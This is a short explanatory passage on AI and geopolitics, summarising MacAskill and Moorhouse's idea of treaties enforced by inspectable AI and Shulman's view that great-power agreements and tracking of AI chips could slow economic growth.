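AI could make promises between rival powers more credible. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries might build a treaty into their automated armies, or have it enforced by an AI that both sides could inspect. Each side would have to trust that the other had no hidden army, factories or data centres. The arrangement could also bind people to a bad agreement indefinitely.

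Shulman has "reasonable hope" that the world won't grow at the maximum possible speed, but doubts that governments will restrict growth drastically. Voters would put up with less delay once they knew that a little more growth could cure the diseases killing their relatives. He thinks a significant slowdown is possible if the great powers agree on limits that reduce their fear of each other. They would have to start early, because a system for tracking the world's AI chips could take years to negotiate and build.
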